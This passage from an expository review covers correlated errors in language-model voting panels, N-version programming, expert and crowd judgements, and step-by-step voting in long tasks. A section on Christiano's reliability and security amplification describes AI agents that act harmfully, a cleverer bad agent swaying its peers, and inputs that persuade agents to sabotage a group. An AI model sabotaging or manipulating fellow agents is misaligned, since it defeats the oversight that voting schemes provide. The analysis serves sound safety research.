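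Contested labels probably don't explain most of the correlation. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models still provided only 2.67 effective votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.30. RewardBench doesn't use human majorities from ChaosNLI, and the correlation there was higher than on MNLI.

Kohli also compared the models with people. Ten human labels per item amounted to between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the nine models provided. But the comparison favours people in two ways. Kohli drew the labels at random from the pooled answers to each item instead of following ten people through the test, which makes the labels independent given the item and removes any habits that particular people have in common. And because the most common human label counts as correct, a large enough human vote is right by definition, even on items where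 most people are mistaken.

### Weighting the votes

Other ways of counting the votes recovered little of the lost accuracy. Kohli tried the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each model's error rates from the votes alone, and a vote weighted by each model's accuracy on other items with known answers. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap to the accuracy predicted for independent errors on any task. A third method, which weighted votes according to the correlations between models, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%.

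Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can overcome the correlation. This seems too strong given his own figures, because giving all the weight to the best model is also a weighting scheme, and it would close 46% of the gap on SNLI, 33% on AlphaNLI and 41% on RewardBench. These percentages are slightly biased towards the best model, since Kohli identified it using the same items, but its 6.5-point lead on SNLI is probably too large to be luck.

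### The average member and the best member

A vote can easily beat the average member of a panel and still lose to the best one. It beats the best member only if the others correct that member's mistakes more often than they overrule its right answers:

$$A_{\text{vote}} - A_{\text{best}} = P(\text{best wrong, vote right}) - P(\text{best right, vote wrong}).$$

Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and two others 75% of the time, on questions with two options. If all errors are independent, a majority vote is right 90% of the time, so the two weaker models add nothing. If the weaker models' errors have a correlation of 0.4 with each other but none with the best model's, the vote is right only 84% of the time, though that is still better than the three models' average of 80%.

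*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) is an influential paper in favour of mixed panels. Across six datasets, a panel of smaller models from different families graded answers better than a single large model and cost less than a seventh as much. Verga and colleagues compared the panel with a large judge of the kind developers usually relied on, such as GPT-4, although Kohli describes this as a comparison with the average judge. Their finding doesn't contradict the later results, because the judge developers usually chose may not have been the best available. The panel also showed less bias towards its members' own answers. Models from other families may not share a model's preference for its own writing, so a mixed panel can outvote it.

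More recent studies allow a direct comparison between voting and the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 305 four-option questions to 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. *Hidden Clones* (2026) covers 17 models that answer questions about images. *BioEVAL* (2026) includes 359 multiple-choice questions on bioengineering, and *SLMJury* (2026) tests how well small models judge whether answers are correct.

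| Study | Models in the vote | Best single model | Vote | At least one model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manrique and colleagues | 15 | 90.5% | 84.3% | 98.4% |
| *Hidden Clones* | 17 | 86.3% | 86.7% | 95.1% |
| *BioEVAL*, best panel of five | 5 | 90.0% | 92.5% | not given |
| *SLMJury*, best panel of three | 3 | 89.6% | 89.6% | not given |

The BioEVAL panel gained the most, about nine extra correct answers. It included a very small model, Qwen-3.5-0.8B, whose mistakes apparently differed from those of the stronger members. But the researchers chose this panel from all possible panels using the same questions they tested it on, so its advantage would probably shrink on new questions. In *Hidden Clones*, five of the 17 models belonged to one family. On 2.5% of questions, the best model was right but the majority was wrong, partly because members of that family made the same errors.

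On Colombian law, the average model was right 74.6% of the time. The vote scored ten points above that average but six points below the best model. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, and Manrique and colleagues conclude that the correct answer is available among the models but voting does not always select it. But at least one model would have been right on 98.7% of questions even if all 15 had guessed at random.

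They also found that models of similar accuracy chose the same options more often than models from the same company did. Much of this agreement follows from the models' accuracy, since two models that are each right about 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of questions. A few of the shared errors came from the test itself. Of the five questions that every model missed, one depended on a document that the models had not received, one was ambiguous and one concerned a contested legal doctrine.

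Voting remains a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know which model is best. Finding out requires testing the models on questions with known answers, and the best model on one subject may not be the best on another.

### When every model is wrong

Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, studied the limit on accuracy that remains even if someone could always choose the right model. A vote can only return an answer that one of the models gave, so if the models are all wrong on a share β of questions, the vote's accuracy can't exceed 1 − β. The same limit applies to *routers*, programs that read a question and choose one model to answer it.

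Fifteen models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an average error correlation of 0.46 on a mixture of four standard tests and 0.38 on the harder MMLU-Pro. Their fifteen votes were therefore equivalent to about two independent votes. On the mixture, Opus 4.8 answered 92.3% of questions correctly, and at least one model was right on 96.7%. Four routers, which choose a model for each question, recovered at most 9% of the difference between those two figures, apparently because a question's wording gives little indication of which model will get it right.

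Average correlation does not determine how often all models fail. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculated the error rate of an unlimited vote by assuming that one hidden, normally distributed factor causes all the dependence. If each model has accuracy *a* and any two models' hidden scores have correlation *r*, the limit is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-a)}{\sqrt r}\right),$$

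where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *a* = 0.7 and *r* = 0.5, voting can lower the error rate from 30% to about 23% and no further.

Josef Chen tested this kind of one-factor model on a larger pool of 67 language models, which also included GPT-5.5. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems from MATH-500, or 5.2%, whereas the one-factor model predicted 2.1%. The 95% interval for the measured rate is 3.0% to 8.1%, and some of the failures may be due to faults in the grading or the official answers. If every model failed on 5.2% of MATH-500, none could score above 94.8%, but Althoubi's reasoning models scored about 96%. Chen's 330 problems may have been harder than the full set.

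In a large panel answering multiple-choice questions, some model will usually pick the right option by luck, which hides how often none of them could answer without guessing. When Chen gave models questions from GPQA Diamond without the options, all of them failed on the same 12.7% of questions.

### Forecasts

Averaging models' numerical estimates can work even when the correlation between their errors suggests it should fail. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three act almost as a single forecaster.

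The correlation is high partly because every model's error is measured against the same outcome. Suppose half the events happen, and two forecasters choose probabilities at random, independently of each other and of the events, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Their errors would still have a correlation of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86. Kim and colleagues' résumé analysis has a similar problem, because it subtracts the same human rating from each model's rating.

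Spiro's figures can also be used to calculate the Brier score of the average of the three forecasts. The Brier score is a forecast's average squared error, so lower is better. The three models scored 0.183, 0.161 and 0.182. Their biases and correlations imply a score of about 0.150 for the average forecast, better than any single model's. But all three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points. The average forecast would still be 11 points too high, because averaging doesn't remove a shared bias.

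### Finding models that fail differently

A developer's name is a poor guide to independence, so researchers have looked for better guides. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared how 38 models write. They collected responses to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much space a compression program saved by compressing two models' responses together instead of separately, because texts that share many patterns compress well together. To remove the effect of character frequency, they repeated the measurement with the characters scrambled.

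They then tested whether models with more similar writing made more similar mistakes on ten other tests. They measured shared failure as the share of questions on which two models gave the same wrong answer, out of those that at least one got wrong. To correct for wrong options that many models choose, they used the rate at which the other 36 models agreed on wrong answers to each question. The correction still uses each model's overall error rate, so questions that are hard for all models can raise the score.

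Tieman and Markou tested pairs of models and found that those with less similar writing tended to share fewer errors. The relationship was weak, with a rank correlation of −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and for how similar the responses were in meaning. The correlation was negative on all ten tests, but the interval excluded zero on only four. Average shared failure, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, fell from 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing to 0.086 for those with the least similar, which is still above chance. Nobody appears to have shown yet that choosing a panel of models with dissimilar writing improves its votes.

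Choosing a panel is easier when the correct answers are known. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members with models that made different errors. The replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd in accuracy, but they raised the panels' accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, evidently because the most accurate models had been voting alike.

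### Disagreement within a panel

Someone who consults several models usually sees their votes without knowing the right answer. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how much disagreement to expect if errors were independent. They call a panel visibly divided when both answers to a two-option question get at least two votes. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but the panel is visibly divided 61% of the time.

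As a panel of *K* independent advisers grows, a correct majority and a visible division both become nearly certain. If each adviser is correct with probability *p*, the chance of a wrong majority shrinks roughly as $\bigl(2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\bigr)^K$, and the chance of a nearly unanimous panel roughly as $p^K$. These rates are equal when 4(1 − *p*) = *p*, or *p* = 0.8. Below that accuracy, a large enough panel is more likely to be divided than to have a correct majority. At 70% accuracy, this first happens with 14 advisers.

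A narrow majority is weaker evidence than a wide one. Fourteen independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 93.8% of the time, but when they split eight to six, the majority is right 84.5% of the time.

Real panels often disagree much less than this calculation predicts. Kohli's panel of nine models was unanimous on 32% of MNLI items, whereas nine independent models with the same average accuracy would be unanimous on about 3%. Sasahara and colleagues call this shortfall in disagreement a dissent deficit. Researchers can use it to detect dependence without knowing the correct answers, but only after allowing for differences in accuracy and for easy questions, on which independent models would also agree.

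## Errors that people share

People who have never met can make the same mistakes because they rely on the same information, have the same misleading intuition about a question, or have learned the same methods. People in contact may also influence one another.

Measuring how strongly people's errors depend on one another requires recording the same people's answers to many questions, which Kohli's comparison with human labels did not do. One of the largest experiments of this kind used computer programs, because running a program on a million inputs tests its author's reasoning on all of them without having to question the author about each one.

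### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In *N-version programming*, several programmers write the same program without consulting one another, and a computer runs every version on each input and uses the majority output. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its flaps and slats, and Swedish railways used two to control signals, which turned red if the programs disagreed. Both systems are safe only if the two programs rarely make the same mistake on the same input.

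Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this with students at two American universities. Nine students in Virginia and 18 in California each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each version then had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every version.

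They ran the 27 versions on a million random inputs. Each version produced 241 true-or-false results per input, and it failed on an input if any result differed from that of a heavily tested reference program. Six versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs.

If versions fail independently, their individual failure rates determine how often two or more should fail on the same input. The probability is 1 minus the probability that none fails, minus the probability that exactly one does. This predicts about 127 shared failures in a million inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Knight and Leveson counted 1,255, about 100 standard deviations above the prediction. Eight versions failed together on two of the inputs.

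Some pairs of programs shared many more failures than others. One program from Virginia failed on 2,297 inputs and one from California failed on 936. If their failures had been independent, both programs would have failed on the same input about twice, but they did so 325 times.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different results when a computer rounds the numbers. Other programmers, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot that the angle at one of them can be 180 degrees as well as 0.

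Knight and Leveson attributed these mistakes to a poor understanding of geometry and computer arithmetic, not to the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped them correct. The common faults in their preliminary analysis all appeared at both universities, so they did not come from a single school's teaching. The most experienced programmer of real-time systems also shared several faults with other participants. The programmers gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had been hardest. But they had probably all learned much the same mathematics, and the experiment can't separate the effect of common training from that of the problem's difficulty.

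### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped propose N-version programming, and three of his former students at UCLA rejected the result. They argued that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults before the versions were accepted. They also considered the testing inadequate and the program too small to allow much diversity. In their own study of six versions of a flight-control program, they found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before acceptance.

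*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered that the UCLA study counted faults but never tested whether failures were independent. Two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults, sometimes in parts of the code that seem unrelated. The reply also argued that the UCLA specification was 64 pages long, compared with six for Knight and Leveson's, because it prescribed the algorithms, which would leave programmers less room to differ.

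Another objection was that failures in a majority of versions do harm only if those versions fail in the same way. This is reasonable when wrong answers can differ, as they do on many questions put to language models. Here each of the 241 results is true or false, so two versions that get the same result wrong must give the same wrong answer. Different versions could still get different results wrong, but the outcome did not change when Knight and Leveson repeated the vote separately for each result.

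They also compared the failure rates in three experiments:

| Experiment | Versions | Test inputs | One version fails | Majority of three fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 1,000,000 | 0.07% | 0.004% |
| NASA and four universities | 20 | 921,000 | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| Kelly, UCLA | 18 | 100 | 27% | 20% |

Voting reduced failures in all three experiments, by a factor of nearly 20 in Knight and Leveson's experiment. If their versions had failed independently, a majority vote of three would have failed on about one input in a million, but their counts imply a rate of about 37 in a million. Voting helped much less in the UCLA experiment, perhaps because the researchers had chosen inputs to check difficult cases.

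The table comes from one side of the dispute. However, the NASA group also rejected the hypothesis that failures were independent, and its result is hard to attribute to careless methods because the group used a development process close to UCLA's and included John Kelly, one of the critics. But nobody had compared development processes on the same program, so the claim that a better process would make failures less correlated remained untested.

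More testing may not solve the problem, because people who write tests can overlook the same cases as people who write programs. Timothy Shimeall and Leveson studied eight programs and found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults that caused correlated failures. Testing can therefore make each version more reliable while leaving the faults that remain more alike across versions. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off.

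### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how programmers who work independently can produce programs that fail on the same inputs. Let *q*(*x*) be the share of all potential programmers whose program would fail on input *x*. This is 1 − θ in the earlier model of questions of unequal difficulty, with inputs in place of questions.

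As in that model, the programs of two programmers picked at random both fail on input *x* with probability *q*(*x*)². If $\bar q$ is the average of *q* over all inputs, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \mathbb{E}[q^2] = \bar q^{\,2} + \operatorname{Var}(q).$$

Independent failures would give only the first term, so the excess is the variance of difficulty. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails together 26% of the time, instead of the 25% expected if they were independent.

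A difference of one percentage point seems harmless, but the same kind of dependence matters much more when failures are rare. In terms of the error correlation ρ, joint failures exceed the independent prediction by a factor of

$$\frac{P(\text{both fail})}{\bar q^{\,2}} = 1+\rho\,\frac{1-\bar q}{\bar q}.$$

With a correlation of ρ = 0.03 between their failures, two programs that each fail 30% of the time fail together only 7% more often than independent ones. If each fails 5% of the time, they fail together 57% more often, and if each fails once in 5,000 inputs, they do so about 150 times as often.

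Eckhardt and Lee worked through a hypothetical case in which some inputs are harder than others for all programmers. Every programmer handles the same 99% or so of inputs correctly, and between 1% and 10% of programmers fail on each of the rest. A single program then fails on about two inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five versions would fail on fewer than one input in a billion. Because difficulty varies between inputs, reaching that rate takes 17 versions.

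Knight and Leveson's data show the same effect. An average pair of their programs failed together on about 13 inputs in a million, more than 30 times the rate of about 0.4 in a million expected if they had failed independently. Yet the average error correlation was only about 0.02. Few people would worry about a correlation that small, and a test of a few thousand inputs would probably not detect it.

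The model concerns pairs drawn at random from a population of programmers. Two particular programs can fail on entirely different inputs, which would make them better than independent, but a buyer can't count on finding such a pair without extensive testing. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish independence at the reliability that critical systems need. American aviation rules limit such systems to about one failure in a billion flight hours.

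### The same specification for coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running programs. It combined five agent systems and 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, whereas 115 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently.

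This excess is smaller than the one among the students, but the comparison is misleading because one program failed 10,469 times, which greatly increases the number of overlaps that independence predicts. Among programs in the same language, shared failures were 17 to 155 times the number predicted. Geometry was again the main source of errors. Many programs should have found the smallest circle that encloses three points but computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

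A majority of three programs failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 for a single program, and Ron and colleagues conclude that N-version programming is useful. Much of the reduction came from outvoting one very poor program, which accounted for more than half of all individual failures. The rest of the data fit a simple pattern in which about 18 of the 48 programs fail on nearly the same 419 inputs. On those inputs, a random program fails 38% of the time and a majority of three fails 31% of the time. The study used one specification and one program from each combination, and nobody appears to have replicated it.

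### Experts with overlapping information

Experts who estimate a quantity often learn about it from the same sources. Economists who forecast inflation read the same official statistics, so a misleading figure affects many forecasts at once. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, analysed the value of such experts, focusing on normally distributed errors. A group of dependent experts provides only as much information as a smaller group of independent ones, and each additional expert may soon add very little.

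If all the experts are equally accurate and equally correlated, the smaller number is the effective number of votes described earlier, which can't exceed 1/ρ. Suppose economists' forecast errors each have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and any two have a correlation of 0.6. The error of the average of five forecasts then has a standard deviation of 1.65 points. Adding a sixth economist reduces it to 1.63, and an unlimited number would reduce it only to 1.55, which makes them worth fewer than two independent economists.

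Now suppose the sixth forecaster is less accurate than the others, with a standard deviation of 3 points, but has errors unrelated to theirs. A plain average of the six has a standard deviation of 1.46 points. Adding this forecaster therefore improves the average more than adding any number of forecasters like the first five could.

Experts may also agree without using any of the same information. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, derived the correlation between two judges from five factors. Two describe the environment: the number of *cues*, or pieces of evidence, and how strongly the cues correlate with one another. The other three are how much the judges differ in the cues they use, how much weight they give each cue, and how inconsistent they are. The correlation among the cues was a central factor.

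A simple case shows why. Two doctors judge how ill patients are, and each averages the severity of four symptoms. They have no symptom in common, but any two symptoms have a correlation of *r*. If each doctor uses *k* symptoms, their judgments have a correlation of

$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

If two doctors each judge from a different set of four symptoms, and the symptoms correlate with one another at *r* = 0.5, the doctors' judgments correlate at 0.8. If the symptoms were uncorrelated, the judgments would be too. Giving people different evidence therefore does little to make their judgments independent when the evidence tends to point the same way. Inconsistency lowers the correlation between judges, but only by adding random error to each judge's answers.

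This correlation is between the experts' judgments, not their errors. Two perfect doctors would always agree without ever sharing a mistake. Agreement among experts is a problem only when they agree and are wrong, and their judgments alone don't reveal how often that happens.

### Intuitions that mislead most people

Shared intuitions can mislead a crowd even when its members have the information they need. *Intuitive Biases in Choice versus Estimation* (Simmons, Nelson and colleagues, 2011) studied American football fans who wagered more than $20,000 over a season. The fans bet against a *point spread*, a handicap for the stronger team. With a seven-point spread, a bet on the favourite succeeds only if that team wins by more than seven points.

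The experimenters used spreads that put favourites at a disadvantage, so the underdog was usually the better bet. The fans still chose favourites more often, even when they knew that the spreads were unfair. The bias grew during the season, even as the fans gained experience. Simmons and colleagues attribute this to the way fans explained their wins and losses, which encouraged them to keep following their intuition.

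When the crowd instead estimated the margin of victory, its predictions were unbiased and more accurate. Choosing a side probably leads people to think about which team is better, whereas estimating a margin makes them consider how much better. The error was systematic when the question was asked one way and largely disappeared when it was asked another way, as with a model that misreads one wording of a question.

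People don't always feel less sure of themselves when they are wrong. Koriat (2008), in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, found that confidence depends more on how popular an answer is than on whether it is correct. People who give the most common answer to a question are more confident than those who give a different one, even when the common answer is wrong.

Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, tested how shared errors affect combined answers. He asked people two-option questions separately and recorded their confidence. He then grouped them into pairs who had never talked and, for each question, took the more confident member's answer. In one task, 38 people decided which of two displays contained an odd item. In two others, people judged which of two lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger, and he deliberately included many items that most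 people get wrong.

| Task | Better member | Weaker member | More confident answer | Less confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd item | 67.8% | 67.0% | 69.9% | 64.9% |
| Lines, most people right | 81.6% | 80.6% | 85.0% | 77.1% |
| Lines, most people wrong | 25.0% | 26.3% | 17.1% | 34.2% |
| Shapes, most people right | 83.3% | 84.6% | 86.7% | 81.3% |
| Shapes, most people wrong | 28.1% | 24.1% | 22.5% | 29.7% |

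The better member is the one with the higher overall score, so the weaker member can still do better on some items. Scores are low by definition on items that most people get wrong. The more confident answers were even worse, which the definition does not guarantee, so giving confident people more weight makes the crowd's mistakes harder to correct.

Koriat explains the pattern by proposing that people draw a few considerations at random from a pool that everyone shares, choose the option that most of them favour, and feel confident when the considerations agree. Suppose that 70% of the considerations relevant to Australia's capital point to Sydney, and each person draws five. About 84% of people will answer Sydney, and on average 77% of their considerations will support that answer. For the 16% who correctly answer Canberra, the average will be only 64%. The people who are right are therefore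 less sure on average, although everyone reasons in the same way and nobody has heard anyone else's answer.

Crowds do well when common knowledge is mostly correct. In the odd-item task, where Koriat chose the displays at random, the most confident of three people was right 71.9% of the time, compared with 69.9% for the more confident of two. He found the same advantage for larger groups when people compared the areas or populations of European countries, which he selected to be representative. Someone who can't tell which questions are misleading should therefore usually trust the confident answer. Ralph Hertwig of the University of Basel, quoted in the magazine The Psychologist, considered it a question for future research whether any cues reveal in advance that a question will mislead the crowd.

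### Asking one person twice

People don't always give the same answer when asked a question twice, so one person's answers can be combined too. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler studied this in 2008 with numerical estimates. According to Koriat's summary of this line of research, the average of a person's two estimates was closer to the truth than the separate estimates. People evidently don't use everything they know each time, and some of their error is random.

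Koriat gave the same people his line and shape tasks twice, a week apart. On items that most people got right, choosing the more confident of a person's two answers raised accuracy from 81.2% to 82.5%. On items that most people got wrong, it changed accuracy from 25.0% to 24.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Getting a second person's answer was more useful than asking the same person twice. On items that most people got right, the more confident answer beat the less confident one by 6.6 percentage points when the answers came from two people, but by only 2.7 points when both came from one. Koriat attributes this to the correlation between the answers, which was 0.02 for two people and 0.63 for one person answering twice. At those correlations, two answers amount to 1.96 effective votes when they come from two people and 1.23 when they come from one. Even an unlimited number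 of answers from one person would amount to only 1.6.

Koriat reports the correlation of 0.02 when comparing the gains on items that most people got right. It seems to leave out the difference between those items and the misleading ones, so it does not show that people's errors are independent over all questions. In a test with equal numbers of both kinds, that difference alone would produce an error correlation of about 0.3 between two people. A second opinion can correct a lapse of attention far better than a second attempt can, but it helps much less against an illusion that affects nearly everyone.

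### Seeing other people's answers

Social influence makes people's mistakes less independent. In an experiment published by Jan Lorenz and colleagues in 2011, participants answered general-knowledge questions with numerical estimates. *Self serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (2019) reports that groups were less accurate when their members could see one another's answers, and links such losses to conformity. As people move towards the opinions of others, the group loses the diversity that lets individual errors cancel.

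A loss of diversity does not always make the average worse. Suppose the true value is 100 and five people estimate 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, for an average of 110. If everyone sees this average and moves halfway towards it, the estimates become 90, 100, 110, 120 and 130. By learning from one another, the participants have reduced their average error from 26 to 14, but the group's average is still 110, so someone who combines their answers gains nothing. The estimates are also half as spread out, which makes the group appear more certain even though its average is no more accurate.

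The average does change when some people have more influence than others. If the person who said 150 speaks first and everyone else moves halfway towards that number, the average rises to 130. The others have adopted part of one person's error, as the voters did in the model of opinion leaders. If the first speaker had said 90 instead, the average would have moved from 110 to exactly 100. Influence can improve a group's answer when the influential people are well informed, but the narrower range of estimates looks much the same in either case.

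## Voting inside a tree of subquestions

In 2016 Paul Christiano proposed using votes to stop a growing group of AI agents from becoming less reliable. Suppose an agent handles a hard task by giving parts of it to ten copies of itself, and each copy has a 1% chance of doing something harmful. If one bad copy can spoil the result, the group fails almost 10% of the time. Larger groups built from these groups fail more often, until failure is nearly certain. Christiano called the problem of combining several usually reliable agents into a more reliable one *reliability amplification*.

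His solution uses three agents. They discuss the task, each proposes an action, and each then votes for every proposal it approves of. The group takes the proposal with the most approvals and settles ties at random. If ε is the chance that one agent is bad, at least two of the three are bad with probability

$$3\varepsilon^2(1-\varepsilon)+\varepsilon^3 = 3\varepsilon^2-2\varepsilon^3.$$

At ε = 1% this is 0.03%. Christiano says the failure rate falls from ε to the order of ε², so if each agent fails ten times less often, the group fails about a hundred times less often.

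This works only if the two good agents can tell a good proposal from a bad one when the third agent is bad. If they can't, the group is in effect choosing a proposal at random, so it fails with probability ε, just like a single agent.

Where the votes take place also matters. In the example with ten copies, a vote of three on each part leaves a 0.3% chance that at least one part fails. If three groups of ten each do the full task instead and vote only on the final result, the chance of failure is 2.6%.

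Christiano's scheme also requires that the good agents can agree on an answer. Ordinary computers meet this condition easily, because every working copy of a program gives the same output. But an open-ended task may have 99 good answers and one bad one. If each agent picks one of the hundred at random and the good agents have no way to agree, voting can't bring the failure rate below 1%. Tasks with several steps are harder, because each agent may have its own plan. If the group adopts one agent's first move, the others may not know how to continue, so the agents have to agree on the plan as well.

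The agents must also have roughly equal abilities. A bad agent that is much cleverer than the other two might persuade them, or tip the vote towards whichever of their proposals has a flaw they can't see. The chance that at least one of the three agents is bad is nearly 3ε, so such a group could be less safe than a single agent.

### Inputs on which an agent usually fails

The figure of 3ε² depends on agents failing independently, with the same small probability on every input. A commenter on Christiano's proposal objected that an agent might be very likely to fail on certain inputs, and that voting would then make failure on those inputs even more likely.

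The reader then recognised this as a problem that Christiano had treated separately, under the name *security amplification*. His example is a clever argument that persuades an agent to sabotage the group. Showing the same argument to ten copies of the agent persuades all ten. He calls such an input an attack. His two problems correspond to random and systematic error, although he was concerned with whether agents cooperate, not whether they get their facts right.

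Christiano's answer to attacks is to break each input into pieces too simple to contain one. To measure simplicity, he imagines a procedure that invents questions at random and produces the question *Q* with probability μ(*Q*). The complexity of *Q* is

$$k(Q) = -\log \mu(Q).$$

A question that turns up once in a billion draws has a complexity of about 30, using base-2 logarithms. If the simplest attack on one person has a complexity of 30, and the group can break every question into pieces with a complexity below 30, then nobody in the group sees an attack. Christiano thought testers could directly check about 100 million random questions for attacks, but he considered his definition of complexity provisional.

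Breaking everything down also makes the group lose some of its abilities. For instance, nobody translating a French sentence could look at the whole sentence, so the translation would get worse. Simplicity also probably protects less well against factual mistakes than it might against manipulation. "What is the capital of Australia?" is a very simple question, but many people wrongly answer Sydney.

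### A tree of fifty subanswers

Suppose the original question, at the *root* of a tree, needs correct answers to 50 yes-or-no subquestions. The answerer is always wrong on 2% of subquestions and wrong 8% of the time on the rest. A single answer to a subquestion is then right with probability 0.98 × 0.92, or about 90%, and all 50 are right in only 0.6% of trees.

With a vote of *n* on every subquestion, the chance of a correct root is

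$$\bigl[0.98\,(1-w_n)\bigr]^{50},$$

where $w_n$ is the chance that the majority is wrong on a subquestion with only random errors. For nine votes, $w_n$ is about 0.03%. The middle column of the table gives the results if the 2% is scattered at random over the subquestions.

| Answers per subquestion | Correct roots, systematic errors scattered | Correct roots, one misconception per failing tree |
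|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 14.6% | 39.2% |
| 5 | 29.0% | 78.1% |
| 9 | 35.9% | 96.5% |
| Limit | 36.4% | 98.0% |

Nine votes remove almost all the random error, but more votes can't raise the chance of a correct root above 0.98⁵⁰, or 36.4%. Trees average one systematic error each, and 64% have at least one. For 90% of roots to be correct, the answerer must be systematically wrong on at most about 0.2% of subquestions, however many votes it casts.

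In the last column, the answerer is still systematically wrong on 2% of subquestions, but all these errors come from one misconception that affects every subquestion in a tree. For example, an answerer that misunderstands a tax rule might get every subquestion about that tax wrong and make no systematic errors elsewhere. With enough votes, 98% of roots are correct. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) describes the same effect in a five-step procedure for value-added tax. If errors cluster on the same hard cases, the procedure gets more cases entirely right than expected from the accuracies of its steps, and if they are dispersed, it gets fewer.

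Clustered errors spoil fewer trees than scattered ones but are harder to notice. A scattered error usually appears among correct subanswers, and whoever combines them may see that it doesn't fit. When one misconception affects the whole tree, all 50 subanswers are wrong but may well be consistent with each other, and every vote on them is unanimous.

In this example, the unanimity would be a warning, because random errors would cause some disagreement on about half the subquestions in a correct tree. But this warning fades as the answerer makes fewer random errors. If its random error rate were 0.1% instead of 8%, 64% of correct trees would also show no disagreement among their 450 answers. About 3% of trees without disagreement would then be wrong, only slightly more than the 2% for all trees.

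### A million steps without an error

To have a 90% chance of success on a tree with a million necessary steps, an answerer could be systematically wrong on only about one step in ten million, even with unlimited votes. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues nevertheless had a language model complete a task of this size, the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

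They asked GPT-4.1 mini for one move at a time. Each prompt explained the strategy, which is to alternate between moving the smallest disk to the next peg and making the only other legal move. It also gave the previous move and the current position. The model returned its move and the new position, which went into the next prompt.

For every move, the program collected answers until one had *k* more votes than any other. Suppose each vote is right with probability *p* and all wrong votes agree. Any series of votes that ends in victory for the right answer contains *k* more right votes than wrong ones. Exchanging the right and wrong votes turns it into a series that ends in victory for the wrong answer, and makes it less likely by a factor of (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ. The right answer therefore wins with probability

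$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}.$$

The chance of completing *s* steps without an error is this expression to the power *s*. If the model is right 99% of the time on every step, a lead of three votes gives a 34% chance of completing the 20-disk puzzle, and a lead of four gives a 99% chance. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a long task needs only slightly more votes per step than a short one. This holds only if *p* stays well above one half on every step.

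Meyerson and colleagues also discarded any response that exceeded a length limit or had the wrong format, and asked again. They reasoned that the model's reasoning has gone wrong when it produces such responses. GPT-4.1 mini made roughly one error per thousand responses of normal length, but beyond about 700 tokens (pieces of text) it was wrong around 10% of the time. One long response repeatedly reconsidered which disk was on top and ran out of space before it finished.

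When an answer needed a lead of three votes to win, the program made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Few moves needed more than three votes, so the first three votes on each move accounted for most of the cost.

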